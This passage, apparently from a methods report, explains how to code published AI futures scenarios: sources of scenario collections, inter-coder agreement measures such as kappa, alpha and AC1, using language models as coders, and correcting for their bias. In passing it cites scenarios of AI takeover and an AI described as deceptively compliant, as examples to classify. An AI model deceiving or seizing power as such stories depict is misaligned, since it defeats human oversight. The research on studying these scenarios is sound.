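A coder could save time by starting from an existing collection. The brainstormed list of more than sixty futures is the broadest. It has 73 entries, of which 22 contain no AGI, eight have AGI and human extinction, and 43 have AGI and human survival. Its compiler adds a suggestion only if, in his judgment, it doesn't overlap much with an existing entry. He first rejected a future in which AI withdraws into unknown physics because it resembled one in which AI leaves for a distant galaxy, but the list now includes both.

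Most entries on the list describe an end state in a few sentences, so a coder would have to leave timeline and takeoff speed blank. Some entries would be identical in the coded table. For instance, two of the eight extinction entries differ only in whether the AI that kills everyone is conscious. The list is more useful for finding ideas to search for than as a set of texts to code.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) offers longer stories about how AI might develop, some of them from two small workshops. Its writers draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, and revise it until the objections subside. This probably makes individual stories more believable, but it also biases them towards what the commenters already think. The project aims to cover the range of plausible futures, but its writers have "no particular systematic method" for choosing an unbiased selection. An empty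 cell in the coding of these vignettes therefore shows only that nobody in a small group had written about that future. Since many vignettes are still drafts, a coder would also need to save a dated copy of each.

AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) is a wider list and the closest thing to a coded corpus. It combines the vignettes with other futurist writing and mainstream entertainment, and users can filter it by categories such as "fast takeoff", "government project" and "brain emulations". Its compilers generally include works they find plausible or evocative enough to be worth considering. They warn that many entries are incomplete and that their recommendation ratings are probably inconsistent. A coder could use the categories to find texts, but would need to recode those texts under written rules.

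### Why frequency is not likelihood

Globaia claims that most of the 34 futures on its chart involve surrendering control. Whether that is true depends on how finely Globaia divided the futures, so treating collections like these as samples of possible futures can mislead. Suppose that 18 of the 34, the smallest possible majority, involve surrendering control, and that these include all eight takeover routes. Combining the eight routes into one entry called "AI takes over" would reduce the share to 11 of 27, or 41 per cent, without making any future less likely. Splitting one of the happier futures into ten variants would have much the same effect.

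Globaia was more careful about the probabilities it collected from individuals. It removed any figure it couldn't trace to the person's own words, and it warns that the people quoted are answering at least four different questions. Its only stated requirement for the scenario chart is that each future be plausible. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to draw, but futures with a 1 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance can both meet it, and each gets one dot.

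The same web page includes forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent. These figures don't contradict the chart, because surrendering control is a much broader outcome than extinction. But the forecasters were asked how likely an event is, whereas a dot can be added to the chart without anyone considering likelihood.

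## Measuring agreement between human coders

The 13 daggers in the trial coding of five narratives marked guesses about where a second coder might disagree. At least two coders have to code the same texts separately and compare their answers to find out how often they disagree. If the answers differ a lot, an empty cell in the coded table may reflect who did the coding rather than what authors have written.

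### From training to adjudication

Coders first read the codebook together and practise on a few scenarios that won't count towards the result. Each coder then codes the same small set alone in a pilot round, and they rewrite any rule that they applied differently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in services that run AI models, used this approach. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the 156 incidents using a draft rulebook with four types of cause. They settled their disagreements and refined the rules before five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each.

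In the main round, coders shouldn't discuss the texts or see each other's answers. Ideally, they also shouldn't know what result the researchers hope for, though this is harder to arrange. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) checked 78 historical scenario sets for a pattern in which a field moves from continuity through disruption to transformation. All six members of the research team had worked on earlier projects at the university programme where the pattern was first noticed. A coder who hopes to find gaps has a similar reason to put a borderline scenario in a crowded cell rather than an empty one.

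Large projects often measure agreement between two coders on only a sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a random 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Sampling works well for common values but badly for rare ones. If 5 scenarios in a corpus of 100 have a rare value, a random sample of 10 has a 58 per cent chance of including none of them. Anyone searching for rarely described futures should therefore have both coders read the whole corpus.

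Coders calculate agreement before they discuss their answers, since discussion is meant to remove the disagreements. They then adjudicate by comparing the passages they relied on and choosing a final value, or a third person chooses it. The table should keep each coder's original value beside the final one, with the reason for any change, so that a reader can check whether a gap depends on a single adjudicated decision. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) uses a simpler method and bases its results on the first author's codes. This is transparent, but it makes the results depend on one person's reading.

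### Three measures and an example

Percentage agreement is the number of scenarios that both coders coded the same way, divided by the number they both coded. It is easy to understand but can overstate how reliable the coding is, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree, especially if one answer were much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

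kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the sum, over all values, of the share of scenarios to which one coder gave that value times the share to which the other coder gave it.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative result means that the coders agreed less often than chance would predict.

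Suppose two coders read 20 scenarios and record whether each one contains an AI takeover.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Coder A: no** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 17 of the 20 scenarios, or 85 per cent. If they answered independently, the chance of two yeses would be 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the chance of two noes would be 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Expected agreement is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32.

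Alpha is based on a pool of all 40 answers, 35 yeses and 5 noes. The probability that two answers drawn at random from the pool differ is (2 × 35 × 5) / (40 × 39), or about 0.224. The coders differed on 3 of the 20 scenarios, a rate of 0.15. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.224, or about 0.33.

The two results are close, but kappa uses each coder's own totals while alpha combines them. If A had said yes and B had said no in all three disagreements, alpha would still be 0.33 but kappa would rise to 0.35. Xie (2013) describes this as a well-known paradox, in which unbalanced totals produce a higher kappa than more balanced ones. Coding isn't more reliable when one coder is consistently stricter than the other, so alpha seems the better choice here.

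### Ordered values and missing codes

Alpha can give more weight to worse disagreements. For example, a coder who dates powerful AI before 2030 is closer to one who chooses 2030–2049 than to one who chooses 2050 or later. For ordered values, the weight depends on how many answers fall between the two values. The calculation adds up the uses of both values and of every value between them, subtracts half the uses of the two values themselves, and squares the result.

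Suppose coders used the three date bands 20, 10 and 6 times. A disagreement between the first and second bands has a weight of (30 − 15)² = 225. One between the first and third has a weight of (36 − 13)² = 529, more than twice as much. In an example with four observers and twelve items, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the values as unordered and 0.815 when he treats them as ordered.

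That example also has 7 of its 48 answers missing. Alpha uses every available pair of answers for an item, so a third coder who has time for only half the corpus can still contribute. A scenario with only one answer drops out of the calculation, because there is nothing to compare it with.

"Not stated" counts as an answer, not a missing code, but it can't be ranked among dates. The simplest solution is to calculate alpha twice for the timeline, first with "not stated" as one of several unordered values, and then with only the dates. The second figure alone would hide disagreements between coders about whether a text gives a date.

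### How much agreement is enough

By Krippendorff's usual thresholds, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. An alpha of 0.80 means that coders disagree a fifth as often as they would by chance, and 0.67 means a third as often. In the takeover example, they disagree two thirds as often as they would by chance, which is too often for the coding to be reliable.

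The cut-offs are conventions, and meeting them on each variable may not be enough when searching for gaps. Alpha measures agreement on one variable at a time, but a scenario's cell depends on all five. If two coders agreed on 85 per cent of scenarios for each variable, and their disagreements on different variables were unrelated, they would put a scenario in the same cell only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵).

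### Why rare values lower the score

The low scores in the example reflect both the corpus and the coders. The next table adds a second corpus in which takeovers and other outcomes are about equally common. The coders again disagree on three scenarios, split two and one.

| Corpus | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly takeovers | 16 | 1 | 3 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
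| Evenly mixed | 9 | 8 | 3 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When nearly every scenario contains a takeover, two coders could agree most of the time by answering "yes" almost automatically. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise a scenario without a takeover.

*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) suggests adapting agreement statistics to a specific category when that is what the researcher cares about. In the first corpus, the other coder matched 32 of the 35 yeses (91 per cent) but only 2 of the 5 noes (40 per cent). Someone looking for neglected futures needs the figure for noes. Four scenarios received at least one "no", and the coders agreed on only one of them, so the corpus could contain between one and four futures without a takeover.

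Rare values don't always lead to low scores. Wei and Zhou's two coders sorted 150 AI incidents by area of use, and only two incidents involved games. Alpha for that category was 1, presumably because it is easy to tell whether an incident involves a game. But if the coders had disagreed about one of those two incidents, alpha would have fallen to 0.66, even though they would have agreed on the other 149.

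Small samples make this worse. In the takeover example, if coder A changed one disputed "yes" to "no", kappa would rise from 0.32 to 0.61. If A instead changed to "yes" on the one scenario that both coders had marked "no", kappa would fall to −0.08. A confidence interval shows how unstable such results are. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares two rankings of 17 security risks, one by experts and one from incident data. Its weighted kappa is 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Those are rankings rather than coders' judgements, but kappa for a corpus of 20 scenarios would be similarly unstable.

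### Is the correction too harsh?

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks kappa and related measures give coders unfairly low scores when one value is rare. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) gives an example in which two raters judge 125 cases. Both say yes to 118 and they disagree on the other 7, so they agree 94.4 per cent of the time, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this result counterintuitive.

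His alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess in only some cases. He takes an even spread of answers as a sign of frequent guessing and a lopsided spread as a sign that guesses are few. With two values, if p is the average share of yeses, chance agreement is

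p_e = 2p(1 − p)

In the takeover example, p is 0.875, so p_e is about 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81. The same coding has an alpha of only 0.33, but its AC1 would put it just above the usual threshold for firm conclusions. In the evenly mixed corpus, AC1 is 0.70, so the coders look more reliable by AC1 when one answer is rare.

In 2013, Krippendorff defended coefficients that are low even when coders agree on most items, and Gwet (2013) called his argument "demagogic". Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 and kappa compare observed agreement with conceptually different things, so one can't simply replace the other.

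Both sides have a point. Suppose two coders each judge 95 per cent of scenarios correctly and make their mistakes independently. By Gwet's own formulas, kappa is 0.81 if a value occurs in half the corpus but only 0.45 if it occurs in 5 per cent. The coders are equally careful in both cases, which supports Gwet's complaint. But in a corpus of 2,000 scenarios, 100 of which have the rare value, each coder correctly finds 95 of them and wrongly assigns the value to 95 of the other 1,900, so half of the scenarios that a coder records as having the value are mistakes.

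AC1 is a reasonable supplement as a general check on whether coders are doing their job, but it is a poor guide to whether a rarely described future appears in the corpus. In Gwet's own example, AC1 would be 0.94 even though the two raters never both answered "no" for the same item. A project looking for gaps should report alpha, the matches on each value, and the full table of answers, from which anyone can calculate AC1.

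### Reliability in neighbouring studies

A short search in October 2026 found no agreement coefficient for human coding of AI futures scenarios. The closest study, *Anticipating Impacts*, relied on discussion instead.

Futures researchers have coded many scenarios into archetypes, or recurring types of story. *Scenario Archetypes*, from the Urban Futures research project, sorts more than 160 published scenarios into six types, including Market Forces and Fortress World. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, point out that futurist Jim Dator's widely used set of four archetypes had never been rigorously tested. They derived new types from a large sample of films instead of starting with fixed categories. Peiro, Loup and Aroles, in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, study AI in films using both computational text analysis and interpretation.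 The search found no agreement figures for this work either, though the researchers may have calculated some.

Deriving types from the material, as Fergnani and Song did, raises two questions about reliability. The first is whether two coders would put a film in the same type. The second is whether another team, starting from the same films, would have come up with the same six types. A coefficient of agreement between coders on the first question doesn't measure the second.

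Agreement figures are easier to find for AI incident reports, which briefly describe something that went wrong. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identified the work tasks involved in each incident. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted failures into six classes and compared the author's labels with those of one outside engineer. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) let three coders apply as many tags as they liked to security incidents and measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number that any of them used. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) had 16 volunteers score evaluation reports, rather than incidents, on an ordered scale.

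| Study | What coders recorded | Double-coded sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm; type of failure; whether worse harm was plausible | 150 incidents | alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 |
| Wei and Zhou | Area of use and ethical issue | 150 incidents | alpha 0.94 on average |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved | 100 incidents | kappa 0.89 |
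| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Cause of a service failure | 31 incidents | kappa 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00) |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure | 20 incidents | kappa 1.00 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Open-ended tags | 5 incidents | Jaccard 0.71 on average |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Scores on an ordered scale | 390 judgments | alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |

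The volunteers in the last row gave exactly the same score 85.4 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as in the takeover example, but alpha was at least 0.75. One reason is that most of their disagreements were small. The two scores differed by at most one point in 96.2 per cent of cases. Their answers were probably also spread more evenly across the scale.

A category can have poor agreement even when the average is high. Wei and Zhou's alpha averaged 0.94, but the figure for AI in recruitment, which covered ten incidents, was about 0.44. When an AI system decided to dismiss employees, one coder filed the incident under recruitment and the other under the supervision of workers. The two coders' data would give noticeably different estimates of how often AI recruitment goes wrong.

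The highest figures come from fairly concrete questions, such as what caused a computer service to fail. Jiao and colleagues' coders had more trouble with types of failure that involve judging conduct. They struggled to distinguish violations of social norms from violations of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about types of failure as provisional. Governance and polarity require similar judgments, and scenarios are much longer than most incident reports, so the lower figures in the table are probably the better guide to how much agreement a first attempt at coding AI scenarios would achieve.

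### Why coders disagree

A coefficient counts every disagreement without explaining it. In the takeover example, the three disputed scenarios could have three different causes.

In one scenario, an AI system seizes power in the last chapter, and coder B misses it because B stops reading too soon. Once coder A points to the passage, B accepts the correction, and neither the codebook nor the text needs discussion. Tired or hurried coders make more of these careless errors, so a cluster of them in one batch is a reason to code that batch again.

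In the second scenario, people gradually and willingly hand every important decision to AI. Both coders read the passage correctly, but they disagree because one thinks a takeover requires force and the codebook doesn't specify whether it does. Growiec and Prettner count voluntary transfers as takeovers, and a codebook could adopt or reject that rule in a sentence. The coders would then have to apply the new rule to every scenario, including those they had agreed on, because they may have agreed for different reasons.

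Hines and colleagues' archetypes have a similar problem. They illustrate "collapse" with economic stagnation or recession, and "new equilibrium" with governments bailing out banks in the Great Recession. A scenario with both a recession and bailouts could fit either type. Coders can also disagree because they lack background knowledge. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the three coders disagreed most about types of harm, which two of them knew much less about than the third. The team concluded that coders needed guidelines.

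The third scenario ends with an AI adviser winning a vote to run the government, and the author leaves it unclear whether the system manipulated the voters. If the codebook counts the result as a takeover only if there was manipulation, two careful coders could still disagree despite the clear rule, because the text supports both readings. A tie-breaking rule would produce agreement without making either reading more accurate, so it is better to record both values and mark the scenario as ambiguous.

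To tell these causes apart, coders can record their confidence in each value and the passage that supports it before they see anyone else's answers. After adjudication, two new coders can apply the revised codebook to the disputed scenarios. If a disagreement disappears, the cause was probably carelessness or a vague rule, whereas one that persists more likely comes from the text. Revising the codebook doesn't change the original alpha, so showing that reliability has improved requires a new round of independent coding, preferably on scenarios not used in the revision.

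Coders can also agree on how to label an ambiguous text. In *Evaluation Blindness*, the outside engineer identified four incidents as borderline between classes but gave all four the same label as the author did. Two involved an AI system that invented legal advice or citations. They could count as model errors or, because of what followed, as cases of legal liability, and both people chose liability. The author considers the perfect agreement strong evidence that the classes are clear. But the engineer specialized in evaluating language models and had written a work that the paper cites, so a similar background could also explain why the two labeled the doubtful cases the same way.

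## Using language models as coders

Having two people code every scenario is slow, especially when some are as long as a short book. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can apply the same codebook to hundreds of texts in a few hours. People still have to write its instructions and find its mistakes.

### The procedure

The researcher first puts the codebook in the prompt. A template in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) includes a definition of each code, the content it covers, near misses it doesn't cover, and an example. For a takeoff of under one year, the definition would name the two events that mark the takeoff's start and end. A near miss would be a story whose narrator calls progress "explosive" although three years pass between those events.

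Software can split a long text into pieces, have the model classify each piece, and combine the answers. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that a model may handle complicated criteria better in short passages. But *ChunkRank* (2026) found that splitting made answers no more accurate and no cheaper when the whole document fitted into one request. That test involved answering questions, not coding, but it also showed that splitting can separate facts that belong together. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive five months apart, and a piece containing only one of those events can't show how long the takeoff lasts. It is therefore better to give the model the whole story, with any alternative ending removed so that it codes one ending at a time.

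For each variable, the model should return a value and an exact quotation that supports it. A program can reject any quotation that does not appear in the text, but a person still has to judge whether a real quotation supports the value. The prompt should also allow "not stated", because otherwise the model has to supply a value even when the text gives none. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, gives no value for three of the five main variables.

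The researcher then runs the model several times to see whether its answers are stable. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of events in stories, did this by repeating its annotation three times on 30 stories. Repeating an identical prompt is a weak test, since a model with its randomness turned off will usually give the same answer. Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the codebook entries is more informative.

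Finally, people code a random sample of the texts without seeing the model's answers. They need separate texts for tuning the prompt and for the final check, since a prompt will probably do better on the texts it was tuned on than on others. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which used a model to code how research papers describe their human evaluations, tuned the prompt on 26 papers and checked it on another 125. It reported the model's answers only for questions with an accuracy above 75 per cent. That cut-off would be too low for finding gaps, since 75 per cent accuracy on each of five variables would put only 24 per cent of scenarios in the correct cell if the errors were unrelated.

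The sample can also help with choosing a model. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared three models' labels with human labels, then chose the model that was cheap and accurate enough to use on 25,000 passages.

### How closely models match people

In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that early LLMs matched reference labels more often than crowd workers did. Crowd workers are paid little and often have no training, so they were fairly easy to outperform. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each study had one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy. The table separates the seven studies on which the three researchers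 agreed most from the seven on which they agreed least.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people (without the oldest model) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match a third person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match a third person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and people struggle with the same texts, and that researchers shouldn't assume the person is right whenever the two disagree. Their argument is persuasive for unclear texts. But the three people had no training or practice round, and both of their average alphas are below the usual minimum of 0.67, so matching them doesn't show that a model could match a trained team.

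In the same study, a codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised alpha between the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64 on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Several models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two of the weaker ones got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human coder. At least three people code the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each text, whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining coders.

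Suppose the model does better than coder A on 10 of 80 scenarios, A does better on 6, and they tie on 64. The model does at least as well as A on 74 scenarios (92.5 per cent), and A does at least as well as the model on 70 (87.5 per cent). The model's lead of five percentage points is not statistically significant, but the test lets the researcher subtract an allowance from A's score because human coding costs more. An allowance of ten points raises the lead to 15 points, which is significant, so the model beats A. The model passes the test if it beats at least half the coders, which means two out of three.

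The allowance can determine whether a model passes, so the researcher should choose it before seeing any answers. On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure for projects where different people code different texts. In its experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. A model that passes on news reports could therefore fail on scenarios.

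### Long texts and stories

The evidence is generally better for short texts. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) found that LLM coding of participants' messages met both of their reliability standards on data from three published articles.

Among tests on long documents, the closest to scenario coding used party manifestos. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (AJPS, 2026), LLMs read each manifesto whole, summarised it, and scored the party on six policy dimensions. Their scores typically correlated with expert surveys at between 0.87 and 0.92. But a model that placed every party too far to the right could still have a high correlation, because correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together. Parties also tend to state their positions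 openly in manifestos, whereas a scenario may reveal only in its last few pages that an AI has been deceiving everyone.

Results for stories are mixed. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that correlations between LLM and human annotations are typically low to moderate. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, by contrast, a majority of three human annotators accepted 91.9 per cent of the events that a model had picked out as important, compared with 28.6 per cent of the more difficult decoys. But recognising an important event is probably easier than deciding what it implies about alignment or governance. A short search in October 2026 found no test of LLM coding on AI scenarios, so its accuracy would need to be checked on a sample.

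### Whether models follow the codebook

A model can give the expected answer without applying the written rule. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four small models classify what one political actor did to another in news reports, using 15 categories such as "threaten" and "protest". The paper measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The average F1 was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names. Adding definitions, examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633.

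They then listed the same entries in reverse order, which should have made no difference. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, but the models gave a different answer for 21.2 per cent of the texts. In a scenario project, a change like this could move a fifth of the corpus to other cells while barely affecting accuracy. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so much larger ones may be more consistent, but a researcher can easily repeat the test on any model.

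*Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may rely on the meaning of a concept it learned in training instead of the codebook's definition. This seems a serious risk for AI scenarios because their vocabulary is so contested. For example, a model might classify a takeoff as slow by Christiano's definition when the codebook defines speed by clock time. One way to check is to replace names such as "fast" with neutral labels, keep the definitions, and see whether the codes change.

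When a model and a person disagree, the codebook may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, recommend reviewing five to ten texts for each common type of disagreement and sorting them by cause:

- The model broke a clear rule.
- The human label contradicts the codebook or is inconsistent with other labels.
- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.
- Resolving the case would require a new rule that changes what the variable measures.

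The researcher rewrites a rule only if the third cause explains most of the cases reviewed, then tests the new wording on texts that were not part of the review.

Tai and Li also cite a codebook for whether politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The team had probably developed habits that it never wrote down. A model, like the independent coders, has only the codebook to work from, so any convention that people agree on during a pilot round has to be written into it.

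A codebook written for people may not be the best one for a model. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), codebooks that LLMs revised with targeted advice from experts produced better LLM coding than one that experts had spent months revising. Such codebooks may be harder for people to use, however. A scenario project should probably give people and models the same rules anyway, because otherwise differences in their answers could come from either the coder or the wording.

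### Why an accurate model can still bias a result

An accuracy figure shows how many mistakes a model made, but not whether they skew the results in one direction. Suppose a corpus contains 100 scenarios written as warnings and 100 written as forecasts, with 20 fast takeoffs in each group. A model codes 190 of the 200 correctly, which is 95 per cent. In all ten mistakes, it codes a slow takeoff in a warning as fast. The coded table would then show fast takeoffs in 30 per cent of warnings and 20 per cent of forecasts, although the true rate is 20 per cent in both groups.

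In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often LLM coding leads to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one supported by human labels.

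GPT-4o, the best of the models, found a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 32 per cent and reversed the direction of another 4 per cent. Its overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which weights the two kinds of case equally, was 31 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the smallest models. Some models led to the wrong conclusion half the time even on a task they labelled accurately, with an F1 of 0.93.

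Researchers could also get the result they wanted by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. A scenario project can guard against this by fixing its models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

These percentages may be too high for current models, which are more capable than GPT-4o. Many of the datasets also had only one human label for each text, so some of the apparent model errors could be human errors. But a newer model's errors can still be mostly in one direction, so researchers need to check each variable for this bias.

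Repeated runs don't solve the problem, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Different models can also share a mistake, especially if they were trained on similar texts. For example, several models might code *Gradual Disempowerment* as involving misaligned AI because of its section titles, as a keyword search would.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which texts a person should read. Nakamura and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people agreed and 0.250 for those on which they disagreed.

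### Correcting a proportion

If the hand-coded sample is random, it shows roughly how far the model's total is off. The corrected share is:

corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model codes 60 of 200 scenarios, or 30 per cent, as fast takeoff. People code a random 50 of them by hand.

| | Model: fast | Model: not fast | Total |
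|---|---|---|---|
| **People: fast** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **People: not fast** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 14 | 36 | 50 |

In the sample, the model's share is 28 per cent and the people's share is 20 per cent. The model's share in the whole corpus is 30 per cent, so the corrected estimate is 30 + (20 − 28), or 22 per cent. Counts give the same result. The model found four too many scenarios in the sample, which is a quarter of the corpus, and this suggests about 16 too many in the corpus. Subtracting 16 from the model's total of 60 leaves 44 scenarios, or 22 per cent of 200.

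This is the simplest case of two more general methods. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which applies the correction to regressions and other statistical analyses. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the same year, uses a similar adjustment. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being in the hand-coded sample. If people hand-code only the texts that look difficult, the simple formula above no longer works.

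With the answers in the table, the corrected figure has a 95 per cent interval of about 14 to 30 per cent. The 50 hand-coded scenarios alone would give 20 per cent, with an interval of about 10 to 30 per cent, so the model's 200 codes narrow the range only slightly. Baumann and colleagues also found that correction brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. For a corpus of a few hundred scenarios, it may be better to have people code everything and use the model as an extra coder.

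The correction also assumes that the hand-coded values are right. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* acknowledges that errors in them can affect the result, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. For texts with more than one defensible reading, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 36 of 200 scenarios clearly have a fast takeoff and another 20 could be read either way, the share is between 18 and 28 per cent.

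None of these methods can show that a particular cell is empty. The correction suggests that the model found about 16 fast takeoffs too many, but it doesn't identify them among the 150 scenarios that nobody checked. Suppose the model puts exactly one scenario in a cell that is really empty. If that scenario isn't in the sample, which has a three in four chance, the corrected count is one. If it is in the sample, people code it elsewhere and the corrected count is 1 − 4, or minus three. The average over all possible samples is zero, the true count, but no single sample gives that result.

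### Risks in a corpus about AI

A model's training data may include the most famous scenarios or commentary on them. One public summary of *AI 2027* describes the AI system Agent-4 as "adversarially misaligned but deceptively compliant", and a model trained on that sentence could code the alignment outcome without using the story in the prompt. If the commentary described only one ending, the model might also give that ending's values to the other. This is conjecture, but a researcher can easily test it by giving the model only the title and asking for the codes, or by changing the names, dates and outcome in a copy of the story and checking whether the codes change too. Another test is to use new scenarios, such as the second set from the Government Office for Science. It was published on 15 June 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then can't have learned it. If a model did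 much worse on the new set than on older ones, memory could be the reason, though the new stories might just be harder to code.

A model might also infer values from an author's reputation, such as by coding a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as misaligned because the institute is known for warning about misalignment. There is no direct evidence that this happens with scenarios, but there is evidence from related tasks. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models evaluated narrative texts differently when told different things about who wrote them. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between passages by a person and by an AI picked the AI's passage 49.5 per cent of the time without labels. This fell to 41.0 per cent with correct labels and rose to 60.6 per cent when the labels were swapped,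 even though the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI".

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) builds on an Austrian experiment in which human coders rated the same political statements more positively when they carried the Green Party's name and more negatively when they carried the far-right Freedom Party's. It tested each model on 200 statements in five versions, four with different party names and one with none. A scenario project could copy this design by coding each text three times, with its real author's name, a different author's name and no name. If the codes differ between versions, the project should remove authors' names before the main round.

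The least understood risk is that models may be biased when they judge stories about systems like themselves. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that one model gave machine learning research relatively higher quality scores than another did, so at least one of them must be biased.

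Neither study involved coding stories, and it isn't obvious which way a bias would go. A model that favours AI might too readily code a system as acting as intended, while one trained on many stories of AI takeover might code deception where the author described none. To test for either bias, a researcher could write two versions of a short scenario, one in which an AI system manages a country's power grid and one in which a private company does. If the model coded the AI as disobeying its instructions but the company as following them, the difference would have to come from the model, since the events are the same.

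## Measuring distance and coverage

Once the coders have settled on the values, they can calculate how much two scenarios differ and how much of the table a corpus fills. The five British scenarios of 2026 are a convenient example because the Government Office for Science published a score from 1 to 5 for each on six variables.

### Distance between two scenarios

The simplest measure is Hamming distance, the number of variables on which two scenarios differ. It suits variables such as polarity, whose values have no natural order. It is almost useless on the British scores, because every pair of scenarios differs on five or six of the six variables.

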